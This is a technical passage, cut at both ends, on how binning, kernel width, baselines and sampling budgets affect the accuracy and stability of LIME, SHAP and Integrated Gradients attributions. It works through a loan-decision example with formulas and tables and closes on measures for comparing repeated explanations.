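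| Feature value | 4 bins | 5 bins | 10 bins | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3.33 | 0 | −1.11 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 3.33 | 5 | 5.56 | 4.5 |
| 5.5 | 10 | 5 | 5.56 | 5.5 |

Rankings change along with the scores. If two features have the same slope and the applicant's values are 0.5 and 4.5, the features are equally important with four bins, but the second is five times as important as the first with ten. As the bins get thinner, the scores in this example approach the SHAP scores, because the average value in a very thin bin is close to the applicant's own value.

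Garreau and von Luxburg tested the cancellation on a linear model with ten features, using data from the same range and 5,000 samples per run. The scores were clearly different from zero with four bins, but with five bins all ten were close to zero in 100 repeated runs. They object that a user shouldn't be able to erase a meaningful feature by changing the discretization.

A zero is not strange in itself, since SHAP also gives a feature zero when its value equals the background average, and 0.5 is close to average here. But five bins give zero to everyone between −2 and 2, a fifth of the population, while four bins give most of the same people scores of 3.33 or −3.33. That difference is harder to defend, because the number of bins is a choice about how to display a feature, and few users would expect it to determine whether the feature matters.

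Even with the default four bins, a feature's score can cancel out if the data are skewed, as incomes usually are. Suppose the incomes LIME draws in the four bins average 20,000, 35,000, 55,000 and 110,000 dollars. The mean of the first, second and fourth averages is 55,000, the same as the third bin's average. When LIME explains any linear model, it therefore gives income a score of zero for an applicant in the third bin, even though they earn more than most people.

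The dataset that defines the bins matters for the same reason, and it need not be the model's training data. If the user supplied a dataset with more very high earners, so that the top bin averaged 150,000 and the rest stayed the same, the three other bins would average about 68,000. The applicant's income would now count against them, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed.

These signs are easy to misread. In the example with evenly spread data, a score of −3.33 at a value of −0.5 means that people in this bin get a lower output than people in the other bins do on average. A higher value would still raise the output, since the slope is positive everywhere. The displayed statement, such as "income is between 40,000 and 60,000", correctly refers to the bin, but a reader who sees a negative bar next to the word "income" may well conclude that earning more would lower the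 output.

Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins, or none at all, if the exact value matters. Without bins, the surrogate's coefficients behave more like slopes, so they measure something different. The contributor guide in the library's repository calls bins "definitely more interpretable" but lists finding better alternatives to discretization as an open task.

### When the kernel width matters

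The linear formula does not contain the kernel width $\nu$. The kernel gives the same weight to every bin other than the applicant's, however far away it is, so changing the width can't change the average of the other bins.

The same reasoning applies to any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, even if those functions are nonlinear. Kernel width can therefore change the quantity LIME estimates only when features interact.

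A simple interaction between two features is enough to reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a lender's model uses only loan size and income, each cut into four bins, and a large loan counts in favour of high earners and against everyone else. The applicant is a high earner who wants a large loan. The model outputs +1 if loan size and income are both in the applicant's bins, −1 if only loan size is, and 0 otherwise.

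When the loan is outside its bin, the average output is 0. When it is inside, the output is +1 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise. The score for loan size is therefore

$$\beta_{\text{loan}} = q - (1-q) = 2q - 1, \qquad q = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75\,e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}$$

| Kernel width | Probability that income is in its bin | Score for loan size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | +0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | +0.42 |
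| 0.675 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.06 (library default) | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| No weighting | 0.25 | −0.50 |

For this applicant, moving the loan out of its bin lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the large loan helped. The default explanation would show the loan counting against them. That is correct on average across people with all sorts of incomes, but LIME is supposed to explain the model near this applicant.

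Garreau and von Luxburg also found a sign change in a fitted model. They trained a kernel regressor, a flexible nonlinear model, on the wine data and explained one prediction at many widths, using 100 runs of 1,000 samples each. The score of the third feature changed sign as the width varied. They call this worrying because a user who trusts LIME would report the feature as a positive influence at one width and a negative influence at another. Amoukou and Brunel likewise saw 20% of the coefficients change sign on a credit dataset when they halved the width.

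Decision trees show a related problem. A tree divides the inputs into rectangles and gives a constant output in each. LIME's formula is linear in the model, so the explanation of a tree is the sum of the explanations of its rectangles. It is therefore enough to analyze one rectangle.

Suppose a model with two features outputs 1 when feature A is in its lowest bin and feature B is in its highest, and 0 everywhere else. An input in the lowest bin for both features is as far as possible along feature B from the region where the model outputs 1, and the model's output is constant around it. LIME with the default kernel width still gives feature A a score of +0.22 for this input. The score is only a little higher, +0.34, for an input inside the region.

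This happens because LIME counts mismatched bins instead of measuring distance. The far input shares its feature A bin with the rectangle, so it has only one mismatch, the same as an input right beside the rectangle. Garreau and von Luxburg reproduced this artefact with a fitted tree. They expect it to be less visible with many features, because inputs then line up with a rectangle less often, and they suggest that a distance based on the actual values might fix it.

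A narrower kernel also helps. At a width of 0.5, the misleading score falls from 0.22 to 0.10, and the score inside the rectangle rises from 0.34 to 0.71.

### A different cancellation in the earlier analysis

Amoukou and Brunel also cite a theoretical result from *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) that LIME can lose an important feature when the user changes the kernel width. The finding that width has no effect on linear models concerns a different version of LIME, so the two results don't contradict each other.

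The earlier analysis uses the true distance between a sample and the input to set the weights, instead of the number of mismatched bins. It also assumes that all the data follow a Gaussian distribution. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the weighted samples for a feature with value $x$ are centred on

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\nu^2\mu + s^2 x}{\nu^2 + s^2}$$

This centre moves from the data average towards the input as the kernel narrows. If it reaches the exact middle of the input's bin, the samples inside the bin have the same average as the samples outside it, and the score of that feature is zero. This happens when

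$$\nu^2 = s^2\,\frac{x - h}{h - \mu}$$

where $h$ is the midpoint of the bin. If the right-hand side is negative, no width produces the cancellation.

For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third quartile bin runs from 0 to about 0.67, with a midpoint of 0.34. An input of 0.5 gets a score of zero at a kernel width of about 0.69. A positive slope produces a positive score at larger kernel widths. At smaller ones the score is negative, because most of the nearby samples outside the bin lie just above it.

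Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on the model $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight other features that do not affect its output. At a kernel width of 1, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the score for $x_2$ was close to zero, while the score for $x_1$ was still clearly nonzero.

The earlier paper described the true distance as a smoothed version of the library's distance that behaves the same way. The later paper shows that the two behave differently for linear models. With the library's weights, no kernel width can reduce a linear feature's attribution to zero, though a choice of bins can. A user who sees a feature vanish in the standard library should therefore check the bins first.

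### How little the default width localizes

The library's default width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features, according to its documentation. Snyk's *How to use lime*, a page of code examples, reproduces the source lines that set this width. Those lines also include a square root in the kernel function, which gives exactly the weight $e^{-m/(2\nu^2)}$ used here. Published descriptions of the default differ, and other software can override it. For example, DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* wraps the same LIME explainer with a fixed default width of 25.

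| Source | Default width | Width with ten features | Lowest possible weight with ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME library | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* | $\sqrt{0.75d}$ | 2.74 | 0.51 |
| *Explaining the Explainer* | $0.75d$ | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| DIANNA | 25 | 25 | 0.99 |

The last column is the weight of a sample that shares none of the applicant's bins. A sample that shares all of them has a weight of 1. In the library, the least similar possible sample therefore counts 41% as much as the most similar one, regardless of the number of features, because the squared width grows in proportion to the greatest possible number of mismatches.

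Even that comparison overstates how local the default is. With ten features and four bins each, only about one sample in a million shares all ten of the applicant's bins, so a run of 5,000 will probably contain none. A sample shares 2.5 of the ten bins on average without weighting, and 2.7 with the default weighting. For each feature, the weighting raises the probability of being in the applicant's bin from 25% to 26.7%. With twenty features, it raises that probability only to 25.8%.

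With the default settings, tabular LIME draws random bins from the whole range of the data, and its weights barely favour samples near the applicant. The result is close to a comparison of the applicant's bins with all the others across the whole dataset. The library's README describes LIME as sampling around the input and weighting samples by how close they are, but neither part of that description fits these defaults well.

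Garreau and von Luxburg's formula holds for any positive width, so it covers both $0.75\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{0.75d}$. In the loan example, switching from the first to the second changes the score from −0.32 to −0.37. DIANNA's default gives −0.50, which is the same to two decimals as the score with no weighting.

### Why scores vanish at very small widths

Even if the default width is too wide to be local, Garreau and von Luxburg advise against choosing a much smaller one, partly because they report that every score tends to zero as the width does. Their plots for the wine data show this.

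Their own result for linear models contradicts the claim, because the score doesn't depend on the width. In the example with four bins, it stays at 3.33 times the slope. The claim also fails for models with interactions. As $\nu$ approaches zero, $q$ approaches 1, and the formula becomes the difference between the model's average output when every feature is in the applicant's bin and its average output when only feature $j$ is outside its bin. In the loan example, this difference is 1.

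The claim may come from a remark in the paper's appendix that certain weighted averages within bins approach zero as the kernel width does. That is true when the weights depend on true distance, because samples almost never match the input exactly. With the library's weights, however, samples in the applicant's own bin keep full weight at every kernel width.

The ridge penalty explains why the scores vanish in practice. The formula leaves the penalty out, but the experiments used the library's default penalty of 1. When the kernel is narrow, the samples have so little total weight that the penalty dominates the fit. For a large number of samples $n$, a penalty of size $\rho$ multiplies each score by approximately

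$$\frac{n\,c^d\,q(1-q)}{n\,c^d\,q(1-q) + \rho}$$

The term $n\,c^d$ is the expected total weight of the samples, and $q(1-q)$ measures how much $z_j$ varies among them. Both shrink as the kernel narrows. With ten features, four bins, 5,000 samples and a penalty of 1, the results are:

| Kernel width | Total weight of the samples | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (library default) | 2,587 | 99.8% |
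| 1 | 151 | 97% |
| 0.75 | 15 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3% |

These figures leave out the explained input, which the library adds as one more sample. They fit Garreau and von Luxburg's observation that the penalty makes almost no difference at ordinary widths and starts to matter at small ones. The penalty can't explain the sign change in the wine data, though, because it multiplies the scores by a positive number.

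A small width can cause problems even without the penalty. If the only samples with significant weight share all the applicant's bins, every $z_j$ is 1 for them, and the regression has no variation in the features to fit. The surrogate is then a constant, as the earlier paper notes.

The vanishing scores are therefore estimation error, while the sign changes are changes in the quantity LIME is estimating. This weakens the case for a wide kernel, which makes the scores easier to estimate but the explanation less local. A narrow kernel gives the local explanation LIME was designed for, but the number of samples needed rises very quickly as the kernel narrows. In the ten-feature example with a width of 0.5, LIME would need about 17 million samples for the penalty to remove only 1% of each score.

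## How much error a limited budget leaves

Once the user has fixed the reference, the kernel width and the bins, every score has a correct value, and a bigger budget brings the estimate closer to it. In SHAP and LIME, the remaining error is mostly random and typically halves when the budget quadruples. In IG with evenly spaced steps, the error is the same on every run with the same budget.

### Integration steps in IG

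The flattened model from the first section can be written as $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, its IG score is 1. To approximate the integral, Sundararajan and colleagues cut the line into equal steps, take the slope at the far end of each step, and multiply the average slope by the distance of 2:

| Steps | Where the slope is taken | Slopes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
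| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67, 1.33, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |

The score is $1 - 1/m$ for any odd number of steps $m$, so an error below 5% takes at least 21 steps. Using the slope at the start of each step gives $1 + 1/m$, which is too high by the same amount. The trapezoidal rule averages the two and gets exactly 1 here, but only because the model's bend falls in the middle of a step.

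The completeness check works perfectly in this example. The scores should add up to 1, and the shortfall is exactly the error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in completeness always equals the numerical error of the sum. With several features, however, that is the total of their separate errors $e_i$:

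$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i - \big[f(x) - f(x')\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{d} e_i$$

Errors of opposite sign cancel in this total. Suppose a second feature passes through the same flattened function and the model subtracts it from the first. At the input (2, 2), the correct scores are 1 and −1, but a single step gives 0 for both. The scores still add up to 0, as they should, so the check passes even though both are wrong.

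An image has thousands of pixels whose errors can cancel in this way. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how much error the check fails to detect. Their method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the line from the baseline to the input crosses a finite number of pieces, and the slope is constant within each. The method finds where each piece begins and ends, which gives the exact integral.

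They tried this on three image classifiers with a black baseline. When they chose the step count by checking that the scores approximately added up, the average relative errors were 25%, 24% and 45%, far higher than the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues describe.

Getting within 5% of the exact scores took an average of 137 to 269 steps, depending on the network, using the slope at the near end of each step, and 92 to 223 using the trapezoidal rule. These averages are somewhat too low because they leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps. The trapezoidal rule did worse for some images in every network.

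Sotoudeh and Thakur also noticed cases where five steps happened to give a very accurate answer but four or six gave a poor one. They therefore counted a success only if the error stayed below 5% for the next five step counts. A user who keeps adding steps only until the scores add up doesn't make this check, and may stop at a number of steps where they add up by chance.

The exact calculation needed about 2,600 to 14,000 slopes per image on average. For many smaller networks, this takes a few seconds at most. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running the exact calculation on a test set before deployment and using the results to choose the step count.

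For other networks, comparing scores with those from a longer run at least checks each feature separately. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared IG scores from various step counts with scores from 300 steps on an image classifier, and chose 128 steps. This assumes 300 steps are enough, which may not be true for a more nonlinear model.

The user also has to decide how large a completeness gap is acceptable. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the gap with the size of the model's output. That is reasonable for judging the total, but a gap of 1% of the output could still be larger than most of the individual scores.

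### Background rows in SHAP

A SHAP score is an average of the scores from single background rows, as shown earlier. If those single-row scores have a standard deviation of $s_i$, then with $K$ random rows the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that scores and rankings became more stable with larger backgrounds, and gave this square-root rate as a partial explanation. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so at this rate cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as long.

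Whether an error matters depends on how close the scores are. Suppose the correct scores of two features differ by 0.1, each has a standard error of 0.2 with 100 rows, and the errors are independent and roughly normal. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of $0.2\sqrt{2} = 0.28$, which is nearly three times the true difference. The chance that a run puts the features in the wrong order is

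$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Background rows | Standard error of each score | Chance of the wrong order | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 36% | 46% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 24% | 36% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 8% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.02% | 0.04% |

With 100 rows, two runs agree on the order about half the time. Reducing the chance of the wrong order to 5% takes about 2,165 rows. Hwang and colleagues took 24 hours to compute 9,000 explanations with 100 rows each. With 10,000 rows each, the same explanations would take about 100 days.

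The independence assumption is a simplification, because the same rows determine both scores. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a reversal with 100 rows would fall to 31%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it would rise to 39%. A program that keeps the scores from each row can avoid the assumption by taking the difference between the two features' scores in every row. Dividing the standard deviation of those differences by $\sqrt{K}$ gives the standard error of the average difference.

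Choosing the rows more carefully can also reduce the error. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) calls the usual practice "sample then explain" and proposes "compress then explain" instead, which selects a small set of rows that resembles the full dataset more closely than a random sample would. Like k-means centres, the selected rows should be judged by how close the scores they produce are to the scores from the full dataset.

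The same paper cites a report that the SHAP library's exact explainer draws 100 random rows from the background if it has more than 100. An exact calculation over coalitions can therefore still have error from sampling the background.

### When SHAP can skip sampling coalitions

For some models, a program can calculate Shapley values without sampling coalitions. A linear model with marginal filling needs only the formula given earlier. For decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, warn that TreeSHAP usually relies on a form of conditional filling and so gives different results from the sampling methods. Someone who switches to it for precision should check that the target quantity hasn't changed.

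With few features, the program can evaluate every coalition if it lists them instead of drawing them at random with repeats. Ten features make 1,024 coalitions, which was the whole budget in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. If all 1,024 were equally likely, 1,024 random draws would miss about 37% of them, and KernelSHAP's unequal probabilities raise that share.

Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, compares the problem to collecting coupons, where the last few are the hardest to find. Aanes draws coalitions without repeats and estimates the uncertainty with a form of bootstrap, which resamples the coalitions already evaluated. An ordinary bootstrap can report uncertainty even after the program has evaluated every coalition, when none remains. Aanes's version accounts for the finite number of coalitions.

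Enumeration soon takes a long time if each evaluation is slow. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider banks that want to know why this year's forecast of credit losses differs from last year's. The two forecasts already exist, so $d$ changed inputs require $2^d - 2$ further runs of the forecasting system. For 12 inputs, that is 4,094 runs.

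Sorting the 12 inputs into four groups of three would reduce this to at most 206. The reduction comes from computing a different attribution, the Owen value, which averages only over orderings that keep each group together. Mei and Lin say the bank must justify the groups on economic grounds.

### Sampling coalitions in KernelSHAP

When there are too many coalitions to list, KernelSHAP draws $M$ of them, with probabilities proportional to the weights $\pi(S)$ given earlier. It then solves

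$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{k=1}^{M}\Big(v(S_k) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S_k}\phi_i\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(\{1,\dots,d\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

If the features didn't interact, $v$ would be a sum of separate contributions, the linear function would fit it perfectly, and a handful of different coalitions would be enough for exact scores. All the sampling error therefore comes from interactions. They leave residuals that the linear function can't fit, and chance determines which of those residuals end up in the sample.

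*Improving KernelSHAP*, by Covert and Lee, studies how fast this error shrinks. The rate is hard to derive because the same random coalitions affect both sides of the regression equations. Covert and Lee therefore built a modified version that calculates one side exactly, and proved that it is unbiased and that its variance falls as $1/M$. They could only observe the same rate for the original version, where the variance multiplied by $M$ stayed constant as $M$ grew.

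Mayer and Wüthrich supplied the missing proof in 2025, showing that the error of the original version is approximately normal for large $M$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$. They also gave a formula for its size. In a test with four features and 1,000 repeated runs at each sample size, the formula matched the observed spread well even at 256 samples. The test was easy, since four features leave only 14 coalitions to sample, but a usable formula is still an improvement on estimating the error by repeating the whole calculation.

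An unbiased estimator can still be inaccurate. In Covert and Lee's experiments on four datasets, the unbiased version of an estimator needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, give a general formula that explains the gap. For many Shapley estimators, the leading part of the mean squared error in a score is

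$$\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[a(S)\,\big(v(S) - h(S)\big)\big]$$

Here $a(S)$ is a weight that depends on the sampling probabilities, and $h$ is an approximation to $v$ that the estimator uses, sometimes only implicitly. For the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, $h$ is zero, so the full size of $v$ contributes to the noise. The original KernelSHAP subtracts a linear fit, so only the interactions contribute. Liu and colleagues use the formula to design an estimator that learns a good $h$ and good sampling probabilities from a first batch of coalitions. Their estimator had a lower error than existing ones with the same number of evaluations.

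### Pairing coalitions with their complements

KernelSHAP needs far fewer samples if, whenever it draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains all the other features. Covert and Lee found that the original KernelSHAP, without this pairing, needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples on the four datasets, or about nine times as many on average.

The reason is that pairing cancels interactions between two features. Let $z_j$ be 1 if feature $j$ is in the coalition and 0 if it isn't. An interaction between features $j$ and $k$ adds a multiple of $z_j z_k$ to $v$. In the complement, every $z$ becomes $1 - z$, and the difference between the two is

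$$z_j z_k - (1 - z_j)(1 - z_k) = z_j + z_k - 1$$

With the product gone, the remainder is linear, so the regression can fit it exactly. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP is exact whenever no interaction involves more than two features, as long as the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine a unique solution. For 16 features, 15 suitable coalitions, their complements, and the empty and full coalitions would be enough, for a total of 32 evaluations instead of 65,536. Deep trees and neural networks usually have more complicated interactions, so some error will remain for them.

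An alternative is to sample orderings of the features and pair each ordering with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich show that this method, PermutationSHAP, has an advantage when a model splits into separate parts. In their example, two features interact only with each other, while three others have a complicated interaction. The first feature's exact score is −0.815. PermutationSHAP gave this score from one ordering and its reverse, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 random samples gave −0.859 because noise from the complicated interaction affected the first feature's score.

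But the single pair of orderings did badly on the complicated part, giving one feature 1.48 instead of 0.60. Each pair of orderings also requires more evaluations than a pair of coalitions. When Mayer and Wüthrich accounted for this difference in a test with ten features, KernelSHAP did better.

### Choosing coalitions by leverage

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities favour very small and very large coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace them with probabilities based on leverage, a standard measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression. For this regression, the leverage of a coalition turns out to be

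$$\ell(S) = \binom{d}{|S|}^{-1}$$

The program can pick a coalition size from 1 to $d-1$, with each size equally likely, and then pick one of the $\binom{d}{|S|}$ coalitions $S$ of that size uniformly at random. It reweights the regression to correct for the new probabilities.

Musco and Witter tested this on tree models, using TreeSHAP to compute the correct scores. The table shows the median error with a budget of ten evaluations per feature. Each figure is the square root of their published squared error, so it gives the length of the error vector as a percentage of the length of the correct score vector.

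| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 13% | 5% | 1% |
| Adult | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| NHANES | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| Communities | 30% | 13% | 10% |

The library's version already pairs coalitions and avoids some repeats, and these two changes account for most of the improvement in three of the four rows. Leverage sampling then helps a lot on the first two datasets and modestly on the others. With a 10% error in the whole list, a reader can probably still identify the dominant features, but the minor ones could easily be out of order.

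Leverage sampling also comes with a guarantee for a finite budget. With probability $1 - \delta$, the squared error of the fitted regression is within a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ of the best possible if the number of evaluations is of the order of

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}$$

The scores themselves then satisfy

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ compares what the best linear function leaves unexplained with what it explains. Interactions determine the accuracy here too: $\gamma$ is zero for a model without any, and the guarantee weakens as they grow. In the experiments, the errors of all the regression-based methods rose with $\gamma$.

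Musco and Witter note that Tyler Chen and colleagues later proved finite-budget guarantees for KernelSHAP itself. Liu and colleagues show that their error formula becomes accurate once the sample size exceeds the number of features by a factor that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number. Doubling the number of features should therefore require only slightly more than twice as many evaluations. These results don't establish that 1,024 coalitions are enough for a particular model, because the required number also depends on constants and on the strength of the interactions.

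### Samples in LIME

Garreau and von Luxburg prove a guarantee for tabular LIME, but the number of samples it requires is enormous. For the whole set of coefficients to be within $\varepsilon$ of the target with probability $1 - \eta$, the larger of two conditions at ordinary settings is

$$n \ge \frac{2^{15}\,C^2\,d^7 p^8\,e^{2/\nu^2}\log(8d/\eta)}{c^{4d}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ is an upper limit on the size of the model's output, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the previous section. With ten features and four bins, $2^{15}d^7p^8$ alone is about $2 \times 10^{16}$. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and the library's default kernel width, the full requirement is about $3 \times 10^{20}$ samples, compared with the default of 5,000. A computer making a million predictions per second would take about ten million years to meet the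 full requirement.

The guarantee is this loose because it has to cover every model with bounded outputs, including the worst one. It does contain the familiar rate, since $\varepsilon$ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A standard approximation for regression gives a much better idea of the actual error:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta_j) \approx \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}\;q(1-q)}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \pi_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \pi_k^2}$$

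Here, $\tau$ is the typical distance between the model's output and the surrogate's, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The formula assumes that $\tau$ is similar across samples.

With ten features, four bins and the default width, 5,000 samples give about the same precision as 4,900 equally weighted ones, and the standard error is about 3% of $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.1, meaning the surrogate typically misses a predicted risk by 0.1, each score has a standard error of about 0.003. This is consistent with Garreau and von Luxburg's repeated runs, in which scores from a few thousand samples clustered around the values their theory predicts.

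Narrowing the kernel reduces the effective number of samples to about 750 at a width of 0.75 and to between 2 and 3 at a width of 0.5. With so few effective samples, the approximation fails and the scores are close to meaningless.

### Stopping rules

A program can estimate the error as it runs and stop when the error is small enough, instead of fixing the budget in advance. Covert and Lee suggest stopping KernelSHAP when the largest standard error among the scores is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. To estimate the standard errors, the program fits separate regressions to small batches of coalitions and measures how much the resulting scores vary. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so the program can scale the variance across batches to the full sample.

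The same scaling predicts how many coalitions are needed in total. If the ratio is 4% after 500 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 16 times as many, or 8,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, these predictions were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as samples accumulated.

This rule can still leave the order of features with similar scores uncertain. If the scores range from −2 to 3, the program stops at a standard error of 0.05. Two features whose scores differ by 0.1 and have independent standard errors of 0.05 would be in the wrong order in 8% of runs. To order them reliably, the program would have to compare the error with the gap between their scores.

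The rule also treats the background as fixed. Suppose sampling coalitions contributes a standard error of 0.05 and using 100 random background rows contributes 0.2. If the two errors are independent, the total is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.206$. Evaluating every remaining coalition would only reduce it to 0.2, so it would be better to use additional computing on more background rows.

In 2021, Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang proposed S-LIME, which uses feature rankings to decide whether LIME needs more samples. It works with the version of LIME that selects a few features one at a time, at each step choosing the feature most strongly correlated with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. Before accepting a choice, S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably still rank above the runner-up in a fresh set of samples. If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many samples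 would be enough, draws more and tries again. It needs a limit on the total number of samples, because two exactly tied features would never pass the test.

Dylan Slack and colleagues took a Bayesian approach in the same year. They put a probability distribution over the surrogate's coefficients, which gives each score a credible interval, a range that contains the target value with a stated probability under the model's assumptions. The user chooses an acceptable interval width, and the method uses a small first batch of samples to estimate how many more are needed. If 500 samples give an interval 0.1 wide and the user wants 0.02, making the interval five times narrower takes about 25 times as many samples, or 12,500. Slack and colleagues also developed a version for SHAP.

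The S-LIME test suits an explanation that only lists the top few features, since it adds samples where the choice of feature is uncertain. Intervals are more useful for comparing the sizes of the scores, and they also show when a score's sign is in doubt. But neither rule accounts for the effect of the kernel width or the bins, so an interval can be very narrow around a score that would change sign at another kernel width.

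## How the stability of an explanation is measured

An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when it is computed again for the same model and input. Many papers instead use the word to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. Conti, Parafita and Brando review measures of this second property in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026). Some measures compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, and others compare it with the change in the model's output or internal representation.

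An attribution can be stable across repeated runs without being stable across similar inputs, and vice versa. Tabular LIME's target scores usually stay the same after a small change in income, yet two runs for one applicant can differ. IG with a fixed baseline and evenly spaced steps gives the same scores on every run, but those scores can change quickly between neighbouring inputs. That change may be correct if the model behaves differently at those inputs. Testing a sampling method's sensitivity to the input also requires rerunning it on the unchanged input, because sampling noise would otherwise look like sensitivity.

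### Six measures on one pair of explanations

Suppose a lender explains the same loan refusal twice, changing only the random coalitions of features. Each score is a feature's contribution to the predicted risk of default, and features are ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

| Feature | Run A | Rank in A | Run B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent accounts | 0.100 | 1 | 0.102 | 1 |
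| Income | 0.042 | 2 | 0.039 | 5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.041 | 3 | 0.040 | 4 |
| Savings | 0.040 | 4 | 0.041 | 3 |
| Credit score | 0.039 | 5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| Address | 0.001 | 6 | −0.001 | 6 |

Both runs add up to 0.263, and no score moves by more than 0.003. The usual measures give very different impressions of this pair:

| Measure | Runs A and B | Two identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.0053 | 0 |
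| Top-3 Jaccard distance | 0.8 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.43 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.83 | 1 |
| Sign agreement in the top 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Kendall's W | 0.71 | 1 |

**Euclidean distance** compares the scores themselves:

$$\|\phi - \phi'\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}$$

Here it is 0.0053, about 4% of the length of run A's score vector, so the runs look almost the same.

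**Top-k Jaccard distance** compares the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked features, $T_k$ and $T'_k$:

$$J_k = 1 - \frac{|T_k \cap T'_k|}{|T_k \cup T'_k|}$$

The two top-three lists contain five different features in total and share only one, recent accounts, so the distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If a refusal letter gave the top three features as reasons, two of the three would depend on which list was used.

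The lists change because the four middle scores are only 0.001 apart. Whether a ranking changes depends on the gaps between scores as well as how far they move, and Euclidean distance measures only the movement. If $g$ is the gap between the features ranked $k$ and $k+1$, the smallest change that can make them swap moves each score by $g/2$, a distance of $g/\sqrt{2}$. Below that distance, the top $k$ can't change. For the top three in run A, this limit is 0.0007, and the actual distance is more than seven times that. The top feature's position is much more stable because its lead of 0.058 gives a limit of 0.041.

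Scores can also change while the ranking stays the same. Doubling every score in run A would produce a distance of 0.129 without changing the ranking. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found that cutting age into bins moved SHAP's score for age by up to 59 times its usual noise, while the top three features typically stayed the same.

**Spearman correlation** uses the difference between each feature's two ranks, $r_i$ and $r'_i$:

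$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 20, which gives 0.43. This measure gives every position in the list equal weight, so swapping the last two features changes it as much as swapping the first two. When many features are unimportant, their order can affect the result more than the order of the important ones.

**Rank-biased overlap** gives more weight to the top. It takes the share of features that the two lists have in common at each depth, $A_k = |T_k \cap T'_k|/k$, and averages these shares with declining weights. Hwang and colleagues use this version for complete lists:

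$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{d} p^{\,k-1}A_k + p^d$$

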